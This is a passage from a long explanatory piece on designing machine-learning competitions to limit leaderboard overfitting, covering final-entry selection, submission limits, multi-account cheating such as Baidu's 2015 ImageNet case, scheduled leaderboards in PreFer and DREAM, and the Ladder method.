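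The organisers then released 3,200 new images and gave teams one week to process them. Only 106 of these had hand-drawn outlines and counted towards the score, and competitors did not know which. Outlining the nuclei by hand would have meant drawing roughly 100,000 of them. The short deadline also ruled out very slow programs and made it impractical to compare many settings by eye. The unscored images gave some of the protection that requiring teams to submit code would have given, and the organisers didn't have to label them.

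The 106 scored images came from 15 laboratory experiments that were absent from the training data, so the final stage was also a grouped split. It tested whether programs could handle new experiments, but the final set was small. The winning team scored 0.632, well ahead of the next two at 0.6147 and 0.6141. Since the score was an average over images, a change of 0.07 in one image's score could have reversed second and third place. The number of teams fell from 3,891 in the first stage to 739 with successful entries in the second.

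A second stage gives less protection if it reuses examples from the first. In *Volvo Discovery Challenge at ECML-PKDD 2024* (2024), contestants could submit five predictions a day for a month and received scores on 20% of the hidden answers. In the final phase they could submit three more predictions, which the organisers scored on all the answers, including that 20%. One fifth of any false gain on the reused answers therefore carried over into the final score. Scoring the final predictions on only the other 80% would have avoided this.

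### Choosing the final entries

Competitions commonly have teams name one or two final entries before anyone sees the private scores. Data Science Bowl teams could choose two. Kaggle's server already computes a private score for every submission, so it would be easy to count each team's best one instead.

The reason is the same selection effect that makes the top score on a public leaderboard too high. Suppose a team has several equally good entries with a true accuracy of 80%, and for any two of them, exactly one is right on 10% of the examples. On a private set of 4,000 examples, the best of two such entries scores on average 0.2 percentage points above its true accuracy, the best of three 0.3 points and the best of 100 about 0.9 points. A team with 100 submissions would have an advantage of 0.7 points over an equally good team with two, often more than the gap between finalists. Teams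 would therefore have reason to submit as many slight variations as the rules allowed.

Entrants regularly object to the restriction, usually after seeing that an unselected entry would have placed higher. In March 2026, after a competition on the African platform Zindi, okonp07 (2026) argued in *A Case for Evaluating All Submissions Against Private Data* that the public leaderboard had been a poor guide to the private one, so participants had lost credit for good entries that never counted. okonp07 thought the fair solution was to score every entry and take each person's best result. One person replied that they had finished 141st with an unselected entry that would have placed 10th, and another that they had finished 225th with one that would have come first.

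Those hypothetical ranks compare one person's best entry, chosen with hindsight, with everyone else's entries, chosen in advance. If the organiser had scored every entry, the other competitors would have moved up as well. One person replied that the rule might exist to save computing time, but scoring uploaded predictions takes almost none. The complaint is still partly justified, because an unreliable public score makes the choice of final entries partly a matter of luck. A larger public set or more careful testing by entrants on their own training data would reduce that luck.

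The restriction also matters less when the final set is large. Netflix judged all qualifying submissions by their test scores and did not ask teams to name final entries. Skipping that step did little harm because the test set had 1.4 million ratings. If two sets of predictions typically differ by 0.05 stars, chance shifts the difference between their RMSEs by only about 0.00004, which is less than one unit in the last digit Netflix reported.

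Some organisers select the final entries automatically. Criteo's *Final Phase HOWTO*, for an advertising competition, says that each team's top two submissions from the development phase move to the final leaderboard. This prevents selection on private scores, but it forces entrants to rely on the public score even if they have better evidence. Automatic selection can also depend on the order of submission. In *Sélection of submissions for final round*, goulagman (2021) complained that the platform had apparently carried over only submissions that were the entrant's best when submitted. The entry that did best in the final round was only second best in development, and it would not have qualified if goulagman had submitted it after the best one.

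A compromise is to accept a few final entries and count only the best. Armato and colleagues allowed three programs per participant and revealed no test scores until the end. In the example above, a limit of three entries keeps the excess to about 0.3 points.

Even with one entry per team, the winner's private score is slightly too high, because the organiser has picked the highest of many. Salganik and colleagues acknowledge this for their 160 submissions but expect the bias to be small. An unbiased estimate of the winner's performance requires another set of examples that was not used to choose the winner.

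### Filtering participants before the final

When more teams reach the final, a lucky team is more likely to beat the best one. Pavao, Liu and Guyon (2022), in *Filtering participants improves generalization in competitions and benchmarks*, regard this as overfitting by the organiser, who uses the final scores to select a winner much as an entrant uses public scores to select a program. They propose admitting only the top participants from the development phase to the final, and found that this reduced the overfitting in results from several past challenges and benchmarks.

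The filter helps because the development ranking is additional evidence about which teams are good, so a mediocre team has to be lucky twice to win. The benefit varies, however. Guyon, Pavao and Liu state in *Machine Learning Competitions*, their slides on the same work, that the method does not always work.

They also derive how many participants to keep for the final. Their model represents noise in each phase by starting from the true ranking and repeatedly swapping two neighbours at random. When φ, the number of swaps divided by the number of participants, is small, the best number to keep is about 1 − 1/ln φ, rounded. With 100 participants and ten swaps, φ is 0.1 and the formula gives one, so the leader of the development phase would win regardless of the final. With twenty swaps, it gives two.

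Such a strict cut is risky because participants may have overfitted the development phase. Guyon and colleagues point out that ranking people by that phase encourages overfitting, for instance through many submissions from multiple accounts. They advise checking teams' identities, limiting submissions and admitting everyone who beats the organiser's baseline program. Qualifying rounds can still remove a large part of the field. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) reports that 48 teams passed the first-round qualifier in a 2022 contest for programs that control characters in a shared virtual world.

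A baseline filter probably does little to improve the choice of winner, since teams below the baseline rarely reach the top by luck. The teams most likely to displace the best one by chance are those just behind it, and a lenient filter won't remove them. The filter mainly saves work when the organiser has to run or inspect every final program.

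## Setting the limit on submissions

A private set can give a fair final ranking even when entrants have overfitted the public set. A submission limit helps protect the public scores from overfitting, and entrants use those scores to decide what to work on and which entries to choose for final scoring. In a competition without a private set, the limit is also the main protection for the final ranking.

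### A planning rule

The number of submissions an organiser can safely allow depends on the size of the public set and on how much inflation is tolerable. The boosting attack provides a worst case to plan for. On n yes/no examples, the simple version of the attack raises public accuracy by about 0.23√(k/n) over true accuracy. Setting this equal to e, the largest inflation the organiser will tolerate, and solving for k gives, after rounding:

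k ≈ 20 n e²

With 4,000 public examples and a tolerance of 5 percentage points (e = 0.05), this is 20 × 4,000 × 0.0025, or 200 submissions.

| Public examples (n) | Submissions for 1 point of inflation | For 2 points | For 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | fewer than 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 4,000 | 8 | 32 | 200 |
| 40,000 | 80 | 320 | 2,000 |

Halving the tolerated inflation cuts the allowance to a quarter, whereas ten times as many public examples allow ten times as many submissions.

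The rule is useful for planning but guarantees nothing. An attacker who also uses the low scores, and weights each submission by its score, gains almost 9 points from 200 submissions. Holding that gain to 5 points would require a limit of about 60 submissions. The rule also assumes a score like accuracy, and a log-loss score with many digits can leak far more information. But an attacker who starts from a good program can gain only on the examples where that program's predictions are uncertain. If 400 of the 4,000 examples are uncertain, the simple attack adds about 1.5 points with 200 submissions.

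For k entries fixed in advance and scored on n examples, inflation grows only like √(log k / n). On 4,000 examples, going from 200 equally good entries to 400 raises the best score's expected inflation by 0.1 points, while the same increase raises the inflation from the attack from 5 points to 7.

### How far honest behaviour relaxes the rule

Most real competitors fall between these two cases. Blum and Hardt suggest that many of them overfit so little because they use the public score only to check whether their latest entry is well above their previous best. Such competitors ignore most small differences, so little information about the hidden answers reaches their later entries. A competitor who keeps every change that raises the score, however slightly, doesn't have this protection.

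A generous limit did no obvious harm in a 2022 Kaggle competition. *Segmenting functional tissue units across human organs* (Jain, Godwin and colleagues, 2023) describes how teams wrote programs to outline structures in microscope images for HuBMAP, a project to map the human body. Each team could submit five entries a day for three months, or about 460 in total, and the public set had only 290 images. Even so, public and private scores stayed close throughout, and the final ranking hardly differed from the public one. By contrast, on 290 yes/no answers, the boosting attack could use 460 submissions to inflate the public score by about 26 points. The comparison is rough, because the competition scored how well outlines overlapped, not how many answers were right.

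An organiser with a good private set can therefore reasonably allow several times the planning figure, though the public scores will then depend on how entrants behave. Without a private set, it is safer to stay close to the figure.

### Total, daily, weekly and per-round limits

The planning rule applies to the total number of scores, but many organisers limit the rate instead. Five submissions a day over 90 days comes to 450 per team, which allows a worst case of about 7.5 points on 4,000 public examples. Three a week comes to 39 over the same period, with a worst case of about 2 points. Under any rate limit, extending the deadline also increases the total number of submissions allowed.

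A total limit makes the most sense when the hidden dataset is small. *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* (Golob, Oskotsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to predict premature births from vaginal bacteria, part of DREAM, a long-running series of open biomedical challenges. Each team could make five submissions in total and saw its scores on a live leaderboard, and its best submission counted for the final ranking. The scoring data came from only 148 pregnancies, and there was no separate private set. If the score had been accuracy, five submissions would have kept the worst case to between 4 and 5 points. Five a day for the 73 days of the challenge would have allowed 365 submissions and a worst case of about 31 points.

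Some organisers set both a daily and a total limit. In *Submission Limits* (jonanakai, 2026), Zindi explained that it had reduced the limits for a competition on finding fish ponds in satellite data from ten submissions a day and 300 in total to five a day and 100 in total. Five a day over the competition's ten weeks would have allowed about 350 submissions, so it is the total limit that restricts overfitting. The daily limit mainly stops teams from using up their allowance in the first week.

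Two limits are also easier to get wrong than one. On AIcrowd, another platform, tim_whitaker (*Submission Limits*) knew of a limit of 99 for the round but kept hitting a daily limit that the documentation had not made clear, and wasted submissions finding out. In a different Zindi competition, admiral105 (2026, *Submission Limit Clarification (200 vs 300 Submissions)*) pointed out that the rules allowed 300 submissions while the submission page counted up to 200. The correct number was 200, so a team that had planned for 300 would have run out early.

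A limit per round works well if each round has new hidden examples. In *Question for final phase* on DrivenData, wenhaowang- asked about a competition whose final phase allowed up to three submissions on a new, unseen test set. If the rounds reuse the same examples, the organiser has to add up the submissions from all rounds.

Under a weekly limit, entrants need to know when the week begins. In *Urgent*, legend (2026) could not work out how many submissions remained before a DrivenData deadline. The staff explained that the limit was three submissions in any rolling seven-day window, so an entrant regains a submission once an earlier one is more than seven days old. In the same thread, a team reported that its allowance had dropped to zero when it added a new member. It could no longer submit the entry its members had prepared together unless enough of their earlier submissions passed out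 of the window before the deadline.

Kaggle competitions in 2026 used quite different limits. Pokémon's competition for programs that play its trading card game allowed five submissions per team per day from 16 June to 17 August. These programs play matches against each other, so there are no hidden answers to overfit. IOAI (2026), the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, ran a track for AI models in August that allowed 50 submissions per problem in a six-hour window. That is about one every seven minutes, but the total per problem is well below the roughly 300 submissions each Pokémon team could make over the summer.

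Organisers often publish a limit without a reason. The table includes reasons where they gave one.

| Competition | Limit | Most that one team can submit | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ images, Kaggle, 2022 | 5 a day | about 460 | – | Jain and colleagues |
| Preterm birth, DREAM, 2022 | 5 in total | 5 | – | Golob and colleagues |
| DrivenData, 2026 | 3 in any 7 days | about 39 in 90 days | overfitting, in a competition with the same limit | legend |
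| Fish ponds, Zindi, 2026 | 5 a day and 100 in total | 100 | – | jonanakai |
| Card game, Kaggle, 2026 | 5 a day | about 310 | – | Pokémon |
| AI models track, Kaggle, 2026 | 50 per problem in six hours | 50 per problem | – | IOAI |

### Limits that save computing

An organiser who runs entrants' programs may limit submissions only to save computing time, but such a limit should work differently.

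Overfitting depends on how many scores entrants receive. A program that crashes and returns no score reveals nothing about the answers, so it need not count toward a limit meant to prevent overfitting. If the limit is meant to control computing costs, a program that crashes after three hours matters more than one that finishes in a minute. Buying more servers solves a shortage of computing but doesn't reduce the risk of overfitting from additional scores.

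DrivenData's staff made this distinction when Motoki asked why a competition allowed only three submissions in seven days. Another entrant assumed the reason was scarce computing power. The staff replied that the limit was meant to prevent overfitting to the leaderboard data, and that entrants could run their programs on their own machines as often as they liked. When someone complained of waiting more than four hours in the queue, the staff added servers but did not announce a higher limit.

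DrivenData's *Code submission format*, which sets the rules for a later competition on children's reading, limits computing directly. A program may run for at most four hours, and the platform monitors each participant's computing time. Failed runs, cancelled runs and "smoke tests" (trial runs on eight training examples) do not count towards the submission limit. Entrants can read their program's log only for smoke tests, which keeps them from using the log to copy out hidden test data. On Synapse, the platform that hosts the DREAM challenges, the thread *what is the maximum number of submission per day?* describes a similar arrangement, in which entrants get five scored submissions in total and invalid ones do not count.

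Other organisers cut the number of submissions to save money. In its *announcement moving the evaluations to on demand instances*, AIcrowd reduced a daily quota to two to balance computing costs. A lower quota also reduces overfitting, but a quota based on server prices has no particular connection to the size of the public set. A limit on running time saves computing without reducing the number of scores that entrants with fast programs can receive.

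### Why a limit per team does not bound total reuse

A limit of 200 submissions per team still allows 200,000 scores if 1,000 teams take part. To keep the total at 200, the organiser could allow only one submission for every five teams.

The total number of submissions matters because teams learn from each other's scores. In the HuBMAP competition, 1,175 teams made 39,568 submissions, about 34 per team, and published 922 notebooks, documents containing code that others can run and copy. A newcomer who starts from the notebook with the best public score benefits from all the submissions its author made and from its comparison with hundreds of other notebooks on the same 290 images. Sharing notebooks is normal on Kaggle, and Bönisch and Losaria describe an archive of about 5.9 million public ones going back to 2015.

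Sharing rarely produces the worst case for the total number of submissions, because somebody would have to combine all the scores into one entry. The effective k for an entry therefore lies between the number of submissions its team made and the number everyone made, depending on how much the team copied.

Entrants can also exceed the limit deliberately by opening several accounts. Ten accounts with 200 submissions each raise the worst case on 4,000 public examples from 5 points to about 15. DrivenData allows one account per person, forbids sharing code privately outside a team, and disqualifies anyone who tries to get around the submission limit. Such rules can be hard to enforce. In *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors*, Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues (2025) look back on four years of image-recognition challenges in which they limited submissions to prevent overfitting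 to the test set. They saw some evidence that competitors were using multiple accounts to evade the limit, but could not prove it and took no action.

Even members of one openly declared team can use separate allowances. On the medical-imaging platform Grand Challenge, zq1992 (2022) asked in *About the submission limits* whether the limit of two submissions a week applied to each team or each member. The organiser answered that it applied to each team. Another entrant replied that, judging by the leaderboard, every member of one team seemed to be submitting twice a week, and called the challenge seriously unfair. The organisers of a different challenge told saikiran.bonthu (2024), in *How many submissions are allowed in both the categories*, that teams could submit two models for the final test. They admitted they could not prevent a team from submitting two per member and asked teams to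 coordinate.

### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

The best-known violation of a submission limit happened in 2015, when research groups were competing for the lowest error rate on ImageNet. They measured it by submitting predictions to a test server that held the answers. The server's page included the rule "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week." On 19 May, the organisers announced that one group had got around this rule by creating and using multiple accounts (ImageNet, 2015).

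Two weeks later, ImageNet (2015) identified the group as a team from the Chinese search company Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 within five days in March. At two submissions a week, it could have made about 48 over the whole period.

The organisers explained that the extra submissions could have let the team test many slightly different programs and report the best one. The team could also have used the test data to decide which methods to develop further, while other teams had to make that decision using their training and validation data.

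AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) gives Baidu's error rate as 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, on a test set of 100,000 images. Picking the best of many similar programs probably does not explain Baidu's lead of 0.22 points over Google. If 200 programs are equally good, and exactly one of any two is right on 1% of the images, the best score will be only about 0.06 points above the program's true accuracy. These figures cannot show how much the team gained by choosing its methods on the test data.

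The organisers said that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams. They asked the team not to submit to the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. Baidu dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, saying that he had told junior engineers to break the limit. It also introduced employee training and set up a scientific advisory board.

Wu at first apologised for a mistake but later denied cheating. He argued that "you" in the rule meant each person, so the team paper's five authors were allowed about 260 submissions in the time they worked on it. He admitted that the team had twice submitted more than ten times in a week, which broke the rule even on his reading. His argument also does not explain the 30 accounts. Still, an organiser can rule out this defence by writing "per team" in the rules.

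### What a limit costs

A strict limit lets entrants check fewer ideas on the hidden data, but for small improvements they lose less than they might think, because the differences in score are mostly noise. Suppose a change raises a program's true accuracy by 0.2 points, and on 10% of the examples exactly one of the two versions is right. On 4,000 public examples, the better version will score lower about a third of the time.

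The top three teams in the HuBMAP competition made 264, 100 and 255 submissions. With fewer than half as many submissions as the first team, the second finished 0.002 behind it on a scale from 0 to 1. This single result suggests that a strong entry does not require hundreds of submissions, but it cannot show how much the other teams gained from their extra ones.

Rate limits put late entrants at a disadvantage. With three submissions a week, someone who joins three weeks before the deadline gets nine, while a team that joined 90 days before it gets 39. One entrant in Motoki's thread complained that people who had joined two or three weeks before the end could not test their models properly. A total limit gives everyone the same number of submissions, although late entrants still have less time to use them.

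Changing the limit partway through creates another kind of unfairness. In the DrivenData thread *Submission Limit*, entrants objected to a limit of one submission every five days, and one who had joined late expected to manage only a couple. The organisers later raised the limit to one a day for the rest of the competition. One entrant thanked them but had noticed the change too late to benefit from it.

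Many complaints are requests for more attempts. In *Kindly request the possibility of increasing submission opportunities*, dongyang- asked DrivenData for one submission a day instead of three a week. The staff replied that they had chosen the limit intentionally and would keep it. On AIcrowd, in *about the number of submission*, AmaurySu asked for 15 or 20 a day instead of five. AmaurySu's program was more than 90% accurate on data held out from the training set for validation but only about 70% accurate on the test set, and five attempts a day seemed too few to find out why. The organiser answered that with many more submissions, AmaurySu would overfit to the test set while trying to close the gap.

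### Replacing leaderboard feedback with local validation

The organiser advised AmaurySu to split the training data in several ways and check that the scores were consistent. This method uses only answers that entrants already have, so they can test as many ideas as they like.

A common method of local validation is five-fold cross-validation. The entrant divides the training data into five parts, trains the program on four of them and scores it on the fifth. She repeats this until each part has served once as the test data, then averages the five scores. With 20,000 training examples, the average covers all of them, and at 80% accuracy its standard error is roughly 0.3 points, compared with 0.63 for a public leaderboard score on 4,000 examples. Local validation is then more precise than the leaderboard, and it uses no submissions.

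A competitor can also overfit her own validation data by trying hundreds of variations and keeping the best. Her next public score is still a fair test, because she didn't use the hidden answers to choose among them. She needs only a few submissions to check whether her local and public scores rise and fall together. If they do, she can rely on the local scores from then on.

If they don't, the local split probably differs from the organiser's in some important way, for example by putting images of the same patient on both sides. A gap of 20 points like AmaurySu's is far too large to be noise on a test set of any reasonable size. Entrants can fix this by dividing their data the way the organiser did. One entrant in the *Submission Limit* thread recommended keeping one season of the data for evaluation and calculating the competition's score on it, and found that this score matched the leaderboard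 well.

Organisers can make local testing easier by publishing their scoring code and a copy of the test environment. For its 2026 Kaggle competition, in which programs play unfamiliar games, ARC Prize offers a starter kit that runs a program on the public games in seconds on an ordinary laptop. Its guide describes official submission as a separate, deliberate step that counts towards a daily limit.

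Local validation cannot replace the leaderboard when the hidden data are of a kind that entrants don't have. In the HuBMAP competition, all the supplied training images came from one source, the Human Protein Atlas. The private set came entirely from HuBMAP's own laboratories, which had stained and photographed the tissue differently. The organisers' baseline program scored 0.76 on hidden images from the first source and 0.53 on those from the second. An entrant who tested only on the supplied images would have missed most of that drop. The main way to notice it was to submit to the public leaderboard, whose test set included 209 HuBMAP images. In such a competition, a strict limit on submissions seriously hinders entrants unless the organiser also gives them some labelled examples of the new kind.

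## Publishing intermediate leaderboards on set dates

An organiser can control when entrants receive scores as well as how many they receive. On a live leaderboard, such as Kaggle's, entrants see each score as soon as it is ready and can use it in their next submission. An organiser who publishes on set dates scores all entries together at each deadline, so entrants learn nothing more about the hidden answers until the next deadline.

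### How often entrants can react

Adaptive overfitting begins only when entrants react to scores. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues therefore count rounds of adaptivity. A round is a point at which new entries can start to depend on earlier scores. Four intermediate leaderboards followed by a final submission give four rounds (r = 4), however many entries the organiser scores on each date.

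The paper gives an algorithm that keeps all k scores close to true performance, with an error that grows no faster than

√(r log k / n)

For the same k and n, this bound is about 4.7 times as large for 90 daily rounds as for four rounds (√(90/4)). To match the four-round guarantee with 90 rounds, the organiser would need 22.5 times as many hidden examples.

The bound applies to that particular algorithm, called EffectiveRounds, and not to an ordinary leaderboard. EffectiveRounds divides the hidden examples into r samples for computing scores and one much larger sample for checking them. It scores each entry on the current sample and the checking sample, then compares the two scores with slight random noise added. If they are close, it returns the score from the current sample. If they are far apart, entrants have probably adapted to the current sample, so the algorithm returns a noisy score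 from the checking sample and switches to a new sample for later entries. The constants in the proof are too large for practical use. Keeping 200 scores within 5 points of their true values over four rounds, with 90% confidence, would take about 20 million examples.

An organiser who sets the publication dates knows when entrants can react to the scores, so doesn't need an algorithm to detect when they do. Dwork and colleagues point out that using fresh data for each round then gives a comparable guarantee. The table applies this method to 4,000 public examples and 200 scores in total, for entries with a true accuracy of 80%.

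| Schedule | Examples behind each score | Standard error of one score | 95% margin covering all 200 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback until the end | 4,000 | 0.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 4 dates, new examples each time | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 90 dates, new examples each time | 44 | 6.0 points | 32 points |

With four dates, it is practical to split the public set and use a different part for each date. Because the scores would then come from different examples, the organiser should rescore each team's previous entry on the new examples so the team can see whether its changes helped. Splitting the set across 90 dates would make the scores almost useless. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) likewise recommends splitting the data, or a similarly specialised method, when there are few rounds, and adding random noise to every score when there are many.

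Most organisers reuse the same examples on every date and return plain scores. In that case, set dates alone give little protection, because one round of feedback is enough for the boosting attack.

The organiser therefore also has to limit the number of entries it scores on each date. If it scores one entry per team on each of four dates, the worst-case inflation of a team's score on 4,000 reused yes/no examples is about 0.7 points. With one score a day for 90 days, the worst case is 3.4 points. The long wait between dates also gives honest entrants a reason to rely on local validation.

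### PreFer: four dates and two very different data sets

PreFer (Predicting Fertility) was a 2024 competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child from 2021 to 2023. Entrants had data up to 2020. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two data sets. One came from a long-running household survey that asked about topics such as health, values and plans for children. The other came from government registers covering the whole population.

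| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes | 1,382 | about 5.9 million |
| Training set | 987 people | 70% |
| Set for intermediate scores | the 395 people in the final set | 10%, about 590,000 people |
| Final set | 395 people | 20%, about 1.2 million people |
| Standard error of a final score at 80% accuracy | 2.0 points | 0.04 points |
| Scored submissions per team | up to five | one |

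In both data sets, the organisers assigned whole households to either the training or the holdout data. Partners usually have their children together, so a program trained on one partner's outcome could often have predicted the other's. In the register data, the organisers kept married or registered partners together even if they lived at different addresses. For the survey, they drew 30% of the households with a new child and 30% of those without one. This kept the share of people with a new child similar, at 21.5% in the training data and 22.3% in the holdout data.

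The register data were large enough for a separate intermediate set, but the teams had little need for it. The organisers had also marked a tenth of the training data, about 400,000 people, for teams to test their own models on. Most teams did so, and none submitted more than once.

The competition's survey was too small for an additional validation set. PreFer's *For general audience and media* explains that one would have left fewer people to train on, and that continuous scores on the holdout data would have led to overfitting. As a compromise, the organisers scheduled intermediate leaderboards for 22 April, 13 May, 3 June and 29 July 2024, and the final deadline for 16 September. Teams could upload as many versions as they liked, but the organisers scored only the latest one at each deadline.

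The anonymous leaderboard listed every score, but each team could identify only its own. A team could see how far behind it was without learning whose approach to copy, which reduces the risk that one team's entry draws on everyone's feedback.

Data from the same 395 people determined both the intermediate scores and the final survey ranking. Sivak and colleagues describe a single survey holdout set, with no part reserved for the end, and say they allowed only five submissions to prevent overfitting to it. The limit therefore had to protect both the intermediate scores and the final ranking from overfitting.

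The schedule of four intermediate leaderboards was probably strict enough. If the score had been accuracy, a boosting attack using the four intermediate results could have inflated a final score by about 2 points. With one score a day over the 168 days of the survey competition, the attack could have inflated it by about 14 points. Teams also used much less feedback than the rules allowed. The 41 teams made 69 valid submissions in total, so at most 28 of these followed an earlier valid submission by the same team.

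Sampling error was a bigger problem than adaptation. PreFer ranked models by their F1 score, which is high only when both precision (the share of predicted births that happened) and recall (the share of people with a new child whom the model identified) are high. The best survey model reached an F1 of 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.83 (a standard error of about 0.04). Its accuracy was about 91%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. F1 is noisier because it depends mostly on the 88 or so people in the holdout set who had a child. Among the more precise models, the best recall rose from 58% to 66% over the competition, or about seven more of those people identified.

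Even this interval is somewhat too narrow, because it treats people from the same household as independent and doesn't account for 0.76 being the highest of 69 scores. Still, a simple model that used only people's stated intentions to have children scored 0.64, and the winner's lead of 0.12 is probably too large for luck and a few rounds of feedback to explain. Because teams submitted their code, the organisers can also test the models on later years of data, which no entrant could have adapted to.

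The organisers chose five teams for the register competition partly by their results up to that point, including their intermediate scores. According to PreFer's *Submission, evaluation, and winners*, a team's best score counted, whether from an intermediate or a final submission. This favoured teams that entered on every date, since the best of three noisy scores tends to be higher than a single one.

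The best model on the register data had an F1 of only 0.59 (interval 0.589 to 0.593). Part of the difference arose because 22% of the survey sample had a new child, compared with 15% of the register sample, and F1 tends to be higher for more common outcomes. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to match, the best survey model scored 0.63 (0.56 to 0.69), still no worse than the register model. Much of the survey's advantage came from its questions about people's intentions. More elaborate methods did not do better on the register data. A language model trained further on that data scored 0.57, slightly below the winning combination of decision trees.

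Adding the register model's predictions to a retrained version of the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* (Sivak and Stulp, 2026) calls the improvement slight, and it could be partly chance because the holdout set had so few people. The organisers also simulated luck in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that it would limit even a perfectly informed model to an F1 between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey data, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

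### Weekly feedback in the DREAM 9 leukaemia challenge

The organisers of a 2014 DREAM challenge had even fewer hidden examples and gave feedback more often. Teams made predictions about patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, including whether each patient would respond to treatment. They trained on data from 191 patients, and the organisers held back another 100. Teams could have their predictions scored once a week for twelve weeks before the final submission in week 13 (Noren, Long and colleagues, 2016, *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis*).

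To reduce overfitting, the organisers based each of the first eleven weekly leaderboards on a new random sample of 75 of the 100 patients. For week 12 and the final ranking, they used 74 patients, leaving out those for whom some data might have been available elsewhere.

The changing selection makes it hard to learn from small differences between weekly scores. Suppose a set of predictions is right for 80 of the 100 patients. Its accuracy on 75 randomly chosen patients has a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, and the difference between two weekly scores has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Changing the answer for one patient moves the score by at most 1.3 points, so an entrant who changes one answer and sees a higher score the following week can't tell whether the new answer is right.

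The random selection protects much less against adaptation that builds up over many weeks. Any two selections of 75 have at least 50 patients in common, and 56 on average. If the task had been scored by accuracy, a boosting attack with twelve scores on all 100 patients would have gained about 8 points. Scoring a random 75 each week would have reduced the gain only to about 7.

Any such gain would also have carried over into the final ranking, because the weekly scores included the patients used in that ranking. Noren and colleagues acknowledge this leak and explain that they had too few patients to avoid it. If they had decided from the start to exclude the 26 patients they left out of the final ranking, they could have based the weekly feedback on those patients alone. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a weekly score would then have been about 8 points instead of 4.6, too large to guide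 most improvements.

Some evidence suggests that the leak did not decide the winner. The team whose model best predicted response to treatment had used the leaderboard only once before its final submission, so it can't have gained much from adapting to the scores.

Other results from the challenge are harder to interpret. The highest score so far for that task rose by about 6% over the weeks, but with many entries and a new selection of patients each week, it would tend to rise even if no model improved. The organisers also rescored the final entries on 1,000 random selections of 60 of the 74 final patients, and the winner beat the runner-up in 86% of them. But scores vary only about half as much between such selections as they would between new groups of 74 patients. The check also can't detect adaptive overfitting, because it uses patients whose outcomes had already influenced the weekly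 scores.

### How a visible ranking affects effort

An organiser could avoid all of these problems by publishing nothing until the end. One reason to publish a ranking earlier is that it may make teams work harder. In theory, though, seeing strong rivals could lead a team either to do more or to give up.

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 large Kaggle competitions, which averaged 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000. All had a live leaderboard, so the economists built a model to estimate what would have happened without one. In the model, a team decides after each submission whether to make another, by comparing the cost with the improvement in its chance of winning. It always knows its own scores but sees its rivals' scores only if there is a leaderboard. Lemus and Marshall estimated the teams' abilities and costs from real submissions by roughly the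 top quarter of teams, then calculated how such teams would behave with and without a leaderboard.

On average, the leaderboard increased the number of submissions by 21% and the highest score by 1.7%. The increase in submissions came mostly from the stronger teams. The leaderboard helped more when a submission was costly relative to the prize, and when the strong teams' scores varied widely, as they may when a problem allows many different approaches. The model does not include learning during the competition. Each score is a random draw that depends on the team's ability, so the highest score rises largely because there are more draws.

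Teams in the model see their own scores whether or not they see the ranking, so the extra effort comes from seeing their rivals' scores. An organiser who hides the ranking but still returns each team's own score would lose that extra effort while revealing almost as much information about the hidden answers.

A randomised trial supports the direction of these estimates without relying on the model. Lemus and Marshall ran 44 student competitions on Kaggle and gave a public leaderboard to a randomly chosen half. The competitions with a leaderboard received significantly more submissions and reached higher top scores, although they attracted about as many participants as those without one.

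The Kaggle data also show that some teams give up when they fall behind. When a team's best score was one standard deviation further behind the leader's, the probability that it would make no more submissions was 2.8 percentage points higher. There was almost no such effect among the top-scoring quarter of teams.

A sudden improvement in the leading score had a similarly uneven effect. After a submission raised it by at least 0.01, teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more often, while the others submitted about 4% less. This comparison probably exaggerates how differently strong and weak teams react, because teams that keep working after such a jump are more likely to finish in the top ten.

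Losing some trailing teams may be acceptable to an organiser who mainly wants the best winning entry, but it matters more in a teaching competition or when the organiser wants many different approaches. PreFer's anonymous leaderboard would not have prevented discouragement, because a trailing team could still see how far behind it was.

The study compares a live leaderboard with none at all, so it doesn't show how much of the extra effort would remain if the organiser published only four times. It does offer some guidance on choosing the dates. New teams joined the Kaggle competitions at a roughly constant rate, with about a fifth making their first submission in the last fifth of the time. In a competition with open entry, a leaderboard published a quarter of the way through would therefore include only about a quarter of the eventual teams. About 20% of all submissions arrived in the last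 tenth of the time, compared with 6% in the first tenth. An organiser with only a few dates therefore has reason to set at least one late, while leaving teams enough time to act on it. PreFer closed its applications a week before the survey competition began, which made early dates more useful. Its first three leaderboards appeared within nine weeks of the start, and the last came seven weeks before the final deadline.

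## The Ladder: showing a new score only for a clear improvement

Submission limits and set dates both reduce the number of scores entrants receive. An organiser can instead score every submission immediately but show less of the result. Ideally, every score shown would be close to the entry's true performance, however entrants used the earlier scores. Theorists have proved that no practical method can guarantee this for a very long series of submissions. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to provide a weaker guarantee that is still enough for a competition.

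### Why nobody can guarantee every score

The proofs concern questions of the form "what share of all examples has this property?", which a method has to answer from n hidden examples. For instance, a program's accuracy is the share of examples it gets right. If the questions are fixed in advance, a plain average over the hidden examples is enough to answer them, even if the number of questions grows almost exponentially with n.

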